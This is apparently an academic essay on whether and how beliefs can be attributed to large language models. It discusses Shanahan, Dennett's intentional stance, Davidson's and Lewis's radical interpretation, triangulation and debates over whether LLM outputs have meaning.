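# Attributing beliefs to language models without a shared human background

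## How people judge what others believe, and why language models are a different case

Belief attribution means concluding that someone or something believes a claim. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian step off the kerb concludes that the pedestrian thinks the road is clear. Philosophers have long asked what justifies such conclusions, and psychologists have designed experiments to infer what infants and animals believe, since neither can report it. The same question now arises for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from vast amounts of human text and produce fluent answers on almost any subject, but they have no human brain, body or past, so it is unclear how far the methods people use on one another apply to them.

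Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob, whom she has known for many years, which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary LLM chatbot, the same question and gets the same answer. Alice might say that Bob and BOT both knew the answer. Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

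Alice takes a lot about Bob for granted. He has eyes and ears and has used them to learn about the world. He remembers things, including years of dealings with Alice, so he has a fair idea of what she already knows and what she wants to find out. He understands that a person asked the question, and he means to inform her, which Shanahan calls communicative intent. If she doubts him, he can check by going to look, opening a book, asking someone better informed or arguing it out with friends. Bob also has needs. He gets hungry, tired and lost, and a creature that gets lost has some reason to keep its beliefs about places accurate. Shanahan doesn't list needs, but they are part of the common evolutionary heritage that, on his account, people's understanding of one another comes from.

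BOT has almost none of this. It has no senses, no body to look after, no history with Alice and no way to look anything up. Shanahan also denies that it has communicative intent, and the way such a system works helps explain why. Alice sees a conversation, but software has added her question to the end of a script in which a user questions a clever and knowledgeable AI agent. The LLM computes how that script would probably continue, and a sentence naming Burundi is a likely next line whether or not anyone will read it.

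Alice's remark also comes easily to her because people see minds in all sorts of things, a tendency that has little to do with BOT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on why. In a classic experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The psychologist Justin Barrett offers one evolutionary explanation. Someone who mistakes a windblown bush for a predator loses a moment, but someone who mistakes a predator for a bush may be killed, so evolution would favour people who err towards seeing agents.

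Language triggers this tendency especially strongly. Until recently, open-ended, meaningful language almost always came from a person, and *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore use a rule of thumb that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues propose calling the general effect "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, and warn that knowing one is dealing with a computer may not prevent it.

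This research undercuts using the impression of a mind as evidence that an LLM has beliefs, since the impression would probably arise either way. It doesn't show that attributions to LLMs are false, because people also readily see minds in other people, and there they are right. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever resist even the claim about evidence, pointing out that the sense of dealing with a speaker collapses soon after one starts typing to ELIZA but survives long acquaintance with an LLM. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a better performance might just produce a stronger illusion. The point about illusion seems right, but a sceptic could also make it about Bob, and Alice can reject it in his case because of everything else she knows about people.

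### What it is to believe something

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than ordinary English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it, roughly, as the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines it almost identically, as the attitude of regarding something as true. The definition does not mention consciousness, and the word does not imply doubt or reflection. Most adults, for example, believe that they have heads but hardly ever think about it. Philosophers therefore distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person keeps while asleep or busy with something else, from occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of the person's mind.

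Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and people usually interpret the number through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. To someone whose credence in "open" is *c*, the ticket is worth *c* × $1 + (1 − *c*) × $0 on average, which is *c* dollars. If she thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, then *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents. But a person can have a high credence in something without believing it outright. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as unsettled, yet believe outright that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

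Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. Its best-known version goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The first, the physical stance, is to calculate the move from the physics of the machine's circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The second, the design stance, is to follow the program's instructions through to the result, but by 1971 the best programs had grown too complicated for that too. An opponent did better with the third, the intentional stance, which is to treat the system as rational, assign it beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. For the chess computer, this means asking which move is most rational, given the aim of winning and the information the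 machine has about the board. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the strategy works, and thought it made no difference to the predictions whether one spoke of beliefs or of "belief-analogues". In later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, he held that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way this strategy can predict.

Representationalism is the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries its content and plays the right role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for several days, and then tells his daughter while watching a video about molluscs. Representationalists would say that something in Kai's head stored the claim and helped cause his remark. To count as a belief, the stored item must also be available for drawing conclusions and making plans. Jerry Fodor, the most prominent defender of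 the view, thought these items were sentences in an inner language of thought, but other representationalists compare them to maps or to patterns of activity in a neural network.

In one thought experiment, an alien named Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves in every way like his neighbours, but nobody knows what is inside his head. An interpretationist can conclude from his behaviour alone that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist would also have to hold that his head probably contains suitable representations, and would have to withdraw the attribution if it turned out not to.

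LLMs challenge interpretationism and representationalism in different ways. An interpretationist needs behaviour to be consistent, but a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour from an LLM. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. They consider two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case differences between sessions would not be odd. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour, and a model's outputs may often differ from what it believes. A representationalist can examine the model's internal states, so Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle on that account. However, an internal state that steered behaviour under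 one wording and not another would be a doubtful candidate for a belief on that account too.

### How a language model works

An LLM is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "aardvark". To produce longer text, software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

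The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists in a series of steps called layers. At first, the list for "Orleans" contains no information about "New". A mechanism called attention moves information between lists, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "in" comes to contain information about "New" and "Orleans". The model makes its prediction from only the final list for the last token, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that list. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations. The weights, the numbers that determine how the computation runs, are the same for every text.

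Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they give the model the beginning of an existing passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this across a large part of the internet. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the model produces several answers to a question, people or other models rate them, and developers adjust the weights further to make highly rated answers more likely. A chatbot's helpful default persona comes largely from this phase. Post-training also complicates belief attribution, since a model may produce a sentence because raters favored similar ones.

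After training, developers normally leave the weights fixed while people use the model. Everything specific to a conversation is in the context, the text the model receives in one session, including instructions, documents and the conversation itself. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong counter-evidence, and a model with fixed weights seems unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adapt within a session. Given a few worked examples in the context, they often do better on the next case, and their activations change accordingly. On this view, the activations hold something like occurrent beliefs, which respond to evidence, while the weights hold something like dispositional representations, which stop responding to it once training ends.

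Because a model's weights are fixed, a company can also run copies of it in a very large number of conversations at once, each with its own context and none affecting the others. Bob can't be copied this way, so the model raises a new question about whether the believer is the weights, the computer, or one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers favours something close to the last. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", tied to the thread of memory that runs through a conversation. If he is right, two people who get opposite answers from the same model are talking to different quasi-agents, so the answers don't show that one believer has contradicted itself.

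BOT is old-fashioned by the standards of late 2026. Agents are LLMs that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, and they can search the web, read files and run programs. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large objective into smaller ones, write code, test it and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. Such an agent can also do some of the checking that BOT could not. Many products now save notes from one session and put them into the context of the next. This gives the system a kind of memory, but the notes are stored outside the weights, and anyone with access can read, edit or delete them.

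Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, because an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and its behaviour reflects pretraining, post-training, the operator's instructions and the user's all at once, with no clear order of priority. They also object that agents start every session from a blank slate. The weights still carry nothing over from one session to the next, but some products now keep notes. Even with these additions, a model has no hunger, childhood or ancestors.

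### The argument from a missing background

The argument used in the cases below draws on two papers, although neither sets it out in these steps. Shanahan makes the claim about how people understand one another, and Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares the evidence about people with the evidence about models.

1. When people attribute beliefs to one another, they rely on a shared background: similar brains and bodies, and a common evolutionary and cultural history.
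2. LLMs lack that background.
3. So the same answer or action supports a belief attribution less well when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.
4. But researchers can read and alter everything a model computes, and can return it to the same starting state as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a person.
5. So research on what models believe should lean less on the familiar signs, and more on inspection and controlled repetition.

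How strongly a piece of evidence *E* supports the hypothesis *B*, that the subject has a certain belief, depends on the probability of *E* if *B* is true, divided by the probability of *E* if *B* is false. If Bob did not believe that Burundi lay to the south, he would seldom say so. He would have to be lying, joking or guessing, and Alice knows from a lifetime among people how often they do these things and what it looks like when they do. She therefore knows that the second probability is small, and roughly how small. A chatbot might output "Burundi" because something inside it tracks where countries lie, because those words often occur together, because it is playing a knowledgeable character, or because raters liked confident answers. Nobody has comparable experience of how often each of these happens. The ratio could still be large, but no one can estimate it by the usual means, so "less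 well" in the third line is best read as "with much less certainty".

Work on deception gives some direct support for this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that attributing beliefs to models can be significantly harder than attributing them to humans or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Human actors also play parts, but their audience usually knows they are acting.

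Dennett's paper may contain the best objection to the claim about shared background. Dennett thinks we could attribute beliefs to the inhabitants of a distant planet even if they resembled human beings only in moving about, multiplying and reacting to events. We would assume that natural selection had shaped them, work out what they need to survive and what threatens them, and ask what it would be rational for them to do. This method relies only on the categories of rationality, perception and action, not on human feelings or customs. If he is right, people use their common history to judge beliefs because they have it, but they could do without it.

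The objection succeeds against a strong version of the first premise, which says that attribution is impossible without a shared background. It is weaker against the argument as a whole, because Dennett's method also needs something fixed to start from. Dennett says that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other, and that the only fixed points are a creature's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that selection has designed it well. An LLM's behaviour has plenty of regularities, but an LLM has no survival needs. Training selects among possible models, first for predicting text and then for earning good ratings, but it is much less obvious what a system selected in that way would want than what a hungry animal would want. The chess computer had no needs either, but the rules of chess supplied its goal. Neither needs nor rules firmly establish what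 a chatbot would want in an open-ended conversation. An agent with a clearly specified task is closer to the chess computer, and the intentional stance may well be safer there.

Another objection is that models do share some of the human background, because they learn from text that people wrote. Some researchers think this text passes on a good part of human culture, and experiments on the concepts that models form are relevant to this objection. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that models have an architecture unlike the human brain and share no evolutionary or cultural history with people, which leaves interpreters without common ground.

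They give another reason for distrusting behaviour, but it has held up less well. In 2024 they wrote that LLMs do not plan over long periods and have no robust way of affecting the world, so there was little behaviour to interpret. An agent that works through a large programming task leaves a long record of choices, failures and corrections, which gives an interpreter much more evidence than a single sentence about Burundi. The case for looking inside models therefore now rests more on their unfamiliarity than on a shortage of evidence.

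Access to a model's internals is useful but easy to overrate. Researchers who have the weights can see every number in the computation, change one and observe the effect on the output. They can also ask a model a question, reset it, and ask again with one word changed, whereas a person would remember the first time. But, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, the procedures behind these numbers remain opaque, and someone who can read every number may still not know which of them, if any, amount to a particular belief. They therefore propose that an internal state must meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use to count as a belief. Outside researchers can examine the internals of models whose weights have been released, but for most of the leading commercial systems they see little besides text.

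### Having no beliefs, and having beliefs that are hard to establish

The numbered argument is about what would count as good evidence. It doesn't imply that LLMs have no beliefs, and people on both sides of the debate about LLM minds could accept it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the two sides inflationists, who hold that at least some attributions of mental states to LLMs are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists, who deny this. An inflationist can grant that the evidence is hard to interpret, and a deflationist who thinks the very idea of a model with beliefs is confused would see no point in better measurements.

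Shanahan's 2022 paper has often been considered deflationist because it states that a bare LLM, at a fundamental level, only predicts sequences and therefore doesn't "really" know anything. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a model may "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. On this account, post-training makes only a slight difference, since the result is still a model of how text continues, skewed towards what raters approve of.

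Herrmann and Levinstein think the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but they came to track the truth anyway, in some areas and some of the time, because it helped. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to distinguish true sentences from false ones because this improves its predictions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the general mistake the redescription fallacy. Developers pretrain a model to predict tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens completely describes what the trained model does. This seems correct, but it shows only that a model could represent whether a sentence is true. It leaves open whether any model does, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that none may.

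Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that readers had misunderstood him. He writes that he is not a reductionist and does not hold that LLM-based systems are "just" next-token predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Following the later Wittgenstein, he is interested in how people use words. When he wrote that LLMs do not literally have beliefs, he meant that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what an LLM outputs, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. In the original paper, he does state that he is not arguing that an LLM-based system could never, in principle, warrant description in terms of beliefs. But he also writes that the internal mechanisms of a bare LLM cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That reads like a claim about the mechanisms rather than about word use. His reply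 does not address this claim, which experiments can test.

Purely behavioural research has the same gap between words and evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests belief attributions by how well they predict a model's choices in one-off decision problems, and concludes that talk of belief can be a useful abstraction. It concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. An interpretationist will find that denial hard to understand, at least if the attributions also predict behaviour in other tasks. To a representationalist it is reasonable, because such tests examine only a model's outputs and not its internal states.

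For Shanahan, how much caution the word "belief" calls for depends on what the system can do. He treats a bare LLM as a passive function and finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs at all. A chatbot at least behaves, but it cannot look in a pot and report whether there is water in it, and Shanahan sees everyday checks of this kind as the original setting for the word "belief". The word needs fewer caveats for a model that takes in images, fewer still for one that can retrieve web pages or run code, and fewest for one that controls a robot. A coding agent that opens a file, finds that it was wrong about the contents and changes its plan is already some way along this scale. The doubt about evidence need not shrink at the same rate, because even a robot that can check the pot does not share humans' evolutionary history.

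## Interpreting a speaker from scratch: Davidson, Lewis and the language model

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a subject believes, desires and means with no prior knowledge of any of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson named the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), and David Lewis proposed a different version in a reply with the same title (1974). Both wanted to know what makes it true that a person holds one belief rather than another, and each imagined an interpreter who could take nothing about that person for granted. Following the interpreter step by step shows how much of the shared human background she can do without and at which steps she needs it.

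### Kurt and the rain

Kurt says "Es regnet", and anyone who knows German knows he has said that it is raining. Davidson asks what evidence would support this conclusion for an interpreter who knows no German and nothing about Kurt. She can't start from the meanings of his words, which she is trying to find, or from his beliefs, which she can't discover in detail until she understands what he says.

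Davidson allows her one foothold. He assumes she can tell when Kurt holds a sentence true, even though she doesn't know what the sentence means. Her evidence, as Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, is which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances. On Saturday at noon Kurt holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near him. On Sunday it is dry, and he doesn't. After enough observations of Kurt and his neighbours, she can write down a regularity:

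Speakers of this language hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them.

She would like to turn it into a statement about meaning:

"Es regnet" is true when, and only when, it is raining near the speaker.

But Kurt holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. It might mean that it is raining, with Kurt right about the weather, or that it is dry, with Kurt wrong every time. Both combinations predict the same observations, just as many pairs of numbers satisfy *x* + *y* = 10. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that the interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together.

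Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's solution to Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory: hold one unknown fixed and solve for the other. Davidson's interpreter holds belief fixed. The principle of charity tells her to assume that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true and coherent, by her own lights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* accordingly divides charity into coherence (Kurt reasons roughly as she does) and correspondence (he is mostly right about what is around him). Her own view of the weather can then stand in for his, and the combination in which Kurt is always wrong drops out. On Ellis's account, the work goes roughly like this:

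1. The interpreter records which sentences Kurt holds true and what is happening around him at the time.
2. She assumes that he shares her logic and most of her basic beliefs.
3. She takes the sentences that he accepts at some times and not at others, and matches each to whatever in the surroundings seems to cause him to accept it.
4. She uses the words she has learned in this way to work out sentences about things that nobody can point to.
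5. Where the result would make Kurt's behaviour irrational, she attributes an error to him.

The interpreter has little need for the concept of belief as long as she and Kurt agree, because she can talk about the rain without mentioning what he thinks. But suppose he steps under a lawn sprinkler on a dry day and says "Es regnet". She could reinterpret the sentence to cover sprinklers, which would spoil her reading of many of his other remarks, or she could keep her interpretation and say that Kurt falsely believes it is raining.

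Davidson thinks an interpreter has to be charitable, because she could not identify any of the beliefs of someone who disagreed with her about almost everything. On his view, without widespread agreement there is nothing to interpret. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if this were right, traditional doubts about whether the external world exists could never arise, and he thinks they plainly can. He would have the interpreter first establish what the subject perceives, and then assign beliefs and meanings. This is a serious alternative for interpreting Kurt, but it helps less with a model that takes in only text, since nobody knows what it would be for such a model to perceive anything.

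### Karl and the mistakes one would expect of him

Charity in its simplest form sometimes gives the wrong answer. In an example from the philosopher Richard Grandy, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wants Paul's beliefs to be true will decide that he means the man in the garden. But Paul obviously means the man in front of him and has made a mistake that anyone might make. Grandy therefore proposed, also in 1973, a principle of humanity, under which the interpreter should make the connections between the subject's beliefs, his desires and the world as similar as possible to her own.

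Lewis built a related idea into charity itself. His interpreter starts with P, the whole truth about a man named Karl as a physical system, including his movements, every particle in his body, and his entire physical history. From P she must derive his beliefs and desires, as expressed both in her language and in his, and the meanings of his sentences. No real investigator could have P, but Lewis imagines one who does to dramatise a question about how the physical facts determine the rest.

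Charity, on Lewis's version, should allow for Karl's "life history of evidence and training". The interpreter should not credit him with beliefs he has had no reason to form, and should expect him to make the errors that she would have made in his place. More exactly, there must be some inductive method *I*, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, and some system of basic values *V* such that:

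*I*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and *I*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

*V*(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and *V*(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

The signs mean "approximately equal" because upbringing also affects *I* and *V*. Karl may or may not have learned, for example, to distrust hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

Lewis adds five other constraints. The most important, the rationalization principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have had at least as much expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done. The truthfulness principle requires that we assign Karl attitudes that would make him a party to a convention of speaking truly in his language. The others require that finite rules generate his meanings, that he normally be disposed to say what he believes,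 and that his beliefs be the same whether expressed in his language or ours.

Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes before what his words mean, and he treats speech like any other behaviour to be explained. He thinks the approach he draws from Davidson relies too much on language and too little on what people do.

Parts of this method would work on any rational creature in the same world. The interpreter doesn't need to share a human nature with Kurt to record when it rains, to expect him to avoid contradictions, or to check that an action made sense given his aims. But a shared human nature makes it easier to recognise that he holds a sentence true, because people usually show assent with a nod or a confident tone, whereas a stranger from another planet might show it in any way at all. Picking out the rain as what his sentence is about, rather than the wet tarmac or the drop in temperature,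 also depends on both of them noticing similar things.

Grandy's principle and Lewis's version of charity depend most heavily on human nature, because they make the interpreter's own mind a model of the subject's. Lewis says his constraints come from a common-sense "theory of persons", which includes the empirical claim that almost any human being has beliefs, desires and meanings that fit the theory. He makes no such claim about anything else. So the refinement that handles Paul's mistake also makes the method harder to apply to subjects that aren't human.

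### The same steps for a language model

Kurt's interpreter can tell when he holds a sentence true but doesn't know what it means. Someone interpreting an LLM has the opposite problem, because a chatbot's sentences are in ordinary English but nobody can simply see whether it holds one of them true.

In 1973 Davidson pointed out that the problem of interpretation also arises between two speakers of one language, since each assumes that the other means the same by the same words and something must justify the assumption. (Ellis notes that Davidson later gave up the claim that all understanding involves radical interpretation.) Charity gives us a reason to assume that an LLM uses familiar words in their ordinary sense. Suppose someone proposes that "Burundi" in a model's output refers to Kenya. Nearly all the model's statements about Burundi's capital, neighbours and rivers would then be false.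 The ordinary reading makes most of them true, so charity clearly favours it.

However, this justifies only giving the model's words their usual meanings, not assuming that the model believes what it says. When a novelist writes "the tea was poisoned", "poisoned" has its usual meaning, but the novelist doesn't believe that anyone's tea was poisoned. Lewis's interpreter can normally infer Karl's beliefs from what he is disposed to say, unless Karl has some special reason for deception or secrecy. With a model, a request for a speech by a flat-earther is enough to make this inference fail. The probability that the model assigns to a sentence can't replace the attitude of holding it true, because it measures how well the sentence continues the text so far, whoever is supposed to be speaking.

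Lewis's advice to look past language is useful here. If a coding agent outputs that a configuration file is missing and then creates one, its action is evidence that it holds the sentence true. If it outputs the same sentence and then opens the file, an interpreter should doubt that it held the sentence true. A chatbot that only answers questions provides few such checks.

To apply charity, an interpreter also needs to know the subject's history of evidence. For a language model, that history is the training text plus the current context, and a developer who has kept the training text has a fuller record than anyone has of a human life. Sometimes this record is enough to interpret what the model says. For example, a model whose training text ends just before an election may go on naming the previous president. Lewis's version of charity can explain this, because anyone whose news stopped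 on that date would do the same.

Other errors fit less well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. Asked for more, it states that Lu teaches at Harvard, although nothing it was told supports this. A person with the same evidence might guess Harvard, but would know it was a guess. For Lewis's formula to apply, a single method *I* must lead both from human evidence to human beliefs and from a large part of the internet to the model's beliefs. Nobody has shown that such a method exists, and an interpreter cannot easily imagine what she would believe if she had read all that text and never seen anything. She knows even less about *V*, since it is unclear what a model desires, if anything.

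Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C normally stores a particular number in register 17. In one faulty machine the state behaves differently, but it still counts as storing that number, because that is what it does in calculators of this kind. Likewise, Karl has the attitudes that the best overall scheme for his kind assigns to him.

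Copies of an LLM have identical weights, which might make them an even better-defined kind than the calculators, but it can still be unclear whether to interpret a conversation by itself or together with the others. When a model is playing a flat-earther, the conversation by itself suggests a believer in a flat Earth, but as one of millions of conversations with the same weights, it suggests a performance. Chalmers's view that each conversational thread has its own quasi-beliefs would favour interpreting it separately. Lewis expected that it would sometimes be unclear which kind to use, and was willing to say that attitudes are then indeterminate wherever the rival schemes disagree. On that view, many of a model's attitudes could be indeterminate.

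### Triangulation, and what a model is near

The interpreter matched "Es regnet" to rain near Kurt. A chatbot isn't near anything in the relevant sense. Whether the model outputs "It is raining" depends on the text in its context, not on the weather where the computer or the user is. Davidson held that the most basic beliefs are about whatever causes them, so an interpreter who applied his rule mechanically would conclude that the model has beliefs about text.

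That is too quick, because every belief has many causes. Rain fell in Oslo, the user saw it and typed a sentence, and software converted the sentence into tokens. A similar chain through light, eyes and nerves led to Kurt's remark, and nobody thinks he is talking about his optic nerve. Davidson used triangulation to explain which cause counts. Suppose a child is learning the word "table" from an adult. The table causes responses in both of them, and each can observe how the other responds. The two chains of causes meet at the table, so the child's word is about the table. Each can also find that the other has responded wrongly, which gives them a use for the idea of a mistake. Davidson concluded that only creatures that communicate with others can think.

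We can test whether a chatbot is responding to rain or to text about rain by looking at cases where the text is false. If a user types "It's raining here" on a dry day, the model responds as if it were raining. A friend on the telephone would do the same, but the friend has also experienced rain directly.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that this difference matters little, because being told things is one way of encountering facts, and human contact with the world also passes through the sense organs. Someone who doubts one report can ask for another. This reply has some merit. If ten people in Oslo report rain in different words and languages, their reports share no string of text, but all respond to the same rain. An enormous body of human writing contains many such convergences. Even so, the model is connected to the rain only through people. It and a person do not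 both respond to the same shower and then compare their responses.

Models with tools or sensors come closer to completing Davidson's triangle. A model with access to a weather service can contradict the user about the rain. A model shown a photograph of a mug can describe the mug as chipped, and the user can look at the same mug and answer that the mark is a shadow. A coding agent and a programmer can each open a file and find that the other was wrong about its contents. A robot in a kitchen is also physically near the objects it responds to. In these cases the triangle seems to be complete, because both parties respond to a common object and each can observe and correct the other's response.

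An LLM still differs from the child in two ways. A child learns its first words from objects it shares with others and relies on hearsay later, whereas an LLM learns most of its words from text and encounters the objects afterwards, if at all. The LLM's weights are also fixed, so a correction about the mug affects only the current context, unless the product saves a note. It is hard to say how much either difference would have mattered to Davidson. The triangle makes it fairly natural to say that an agent's outputs are about the file it has open, but its outputs about grief or the taste of eel don't obviously get their subject in the same way.

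### Whether the outputs mean anything

Lederman and Mahowald take an interpretationist approach. They judge explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires by their accuracy, their power (whether they make predictions in a wide range of circumstances) and how easy the predictions are to derive. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground lacks power, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this. A woman's desire for coffee is a much better explanation of why she buys some, because it lets us predict, for instance, that she will stop wanting coffee after drinking a lot of it.

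If we suppose that a model believes Lu is a professor of French history, we can also predict that it will describe Lu as doing research, holding office hours and reading French. A full account of the model's training data and weights would be true too, but nobody could derive these predictions from it. Even the invented post at Harvard fits, since a model that has placed Lu there will probably give Lu an office in Cambridge. If the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, an interpretationist would stop attributing the belief to it, and if it did so about everything, she would conclude that it had no beliefs. On this view, a system needs neither consciousness nor a brainlike structure to have beliefs.

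Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument from names, which challenges the view that an LLM is more like a library or a photocopier than a speaker and that its text has only the meaning it inherits from human authors. They show that this view can account for much new text, because a model can recombine words while preserving the patterns that make human sentences intelligible. But they also asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, and no author had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone, so if GPT-4 had such an intention, that would explain how the new name refers to him.

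This is modest evidence, because a reader can identify Robespierre from the description alone and might treat "Marion Starlight" as short for "whoever fits all this". In response to a version of this suggestion, Lederman and Mahowald say that the name would still refer even if a random process had produced the prompt and no user had intended anything. Not everyone will share that intuition, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying that such names refer.

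Cappelen and Dever go much further, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that it understands and answers questions. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic, they argue, knows things about it and therefore believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They refuse to wait for a theory of how words connect to the world, since people knew they could talk about Paris long before anyone had such a theory. They accept that human thinking evolved as a tool for survival, but deny that every thinker must have gone through the same struggle. They point out that most people suppose their gods can think without having bodies.

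The steps in this argument are plausible, so its success depends almost entirely on the starting point. A sceptic will say that people observe only that ChatGPT produces appropriate sentences, and that saying it "understands" is already an interpretation. Nobody demands a theory before we say that a neighbour understands, but in that case our shared human background supports the interpretation.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue in the opposite direction, from a speaker's attitudes to the meaning of the words. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but the thing in the window is sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend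 the point to all language. Any marks or sounds could mean indefinitely many things, and the speaker's attitudes must determine which meaning they have. LLMs lack the necessary attitudes, they argue, so their outputs mean nothing. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning", as they might for an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence.

Some of their evidence about LLMs is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" identically whether the text is about animals or sport. The computation does start with the same list of numbers for "bat" in both cases, but attention soon makes the list for "bat" after "the cricketer picked up his" differ from the one in a text about caves. They also infer from the training objective that any beliefs a model has could only be about tokens, which looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

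Another argument concerns an imaginary language, English*, whose sentences look exactly like English but mean wildly different things. A model trained on English* texts that matched ours letter for letter would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical patterns, not to whether text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also treat the two languages identically, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. A copy of an English* page means what the page means in English*. The example therefore doesn't rule out that a model's text inherits its meaning from whichever community wrote the training data.

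Hattiangadi and Schoubye's central claim, that meaning requires intentions, survives these criticisms. But they need a separate reason to deny that models have intentions, and they look for it in how models process text. An interpretationist won't accept settling the question of intentions first in this way. On Davidson's approach, the interpreter assigns beliefs, intentions and meanings together to make sense of behaviour, and if the result explains the behaviour well, internal processing doesn't count against it. Whether the outputs have meaning therefore depends largely on the older disagreement between interpretationism and representationalism. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nonetheless agree that people can gain knowledge by reading the outputs as ordinary English.

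### Solving for beliefs from the computation

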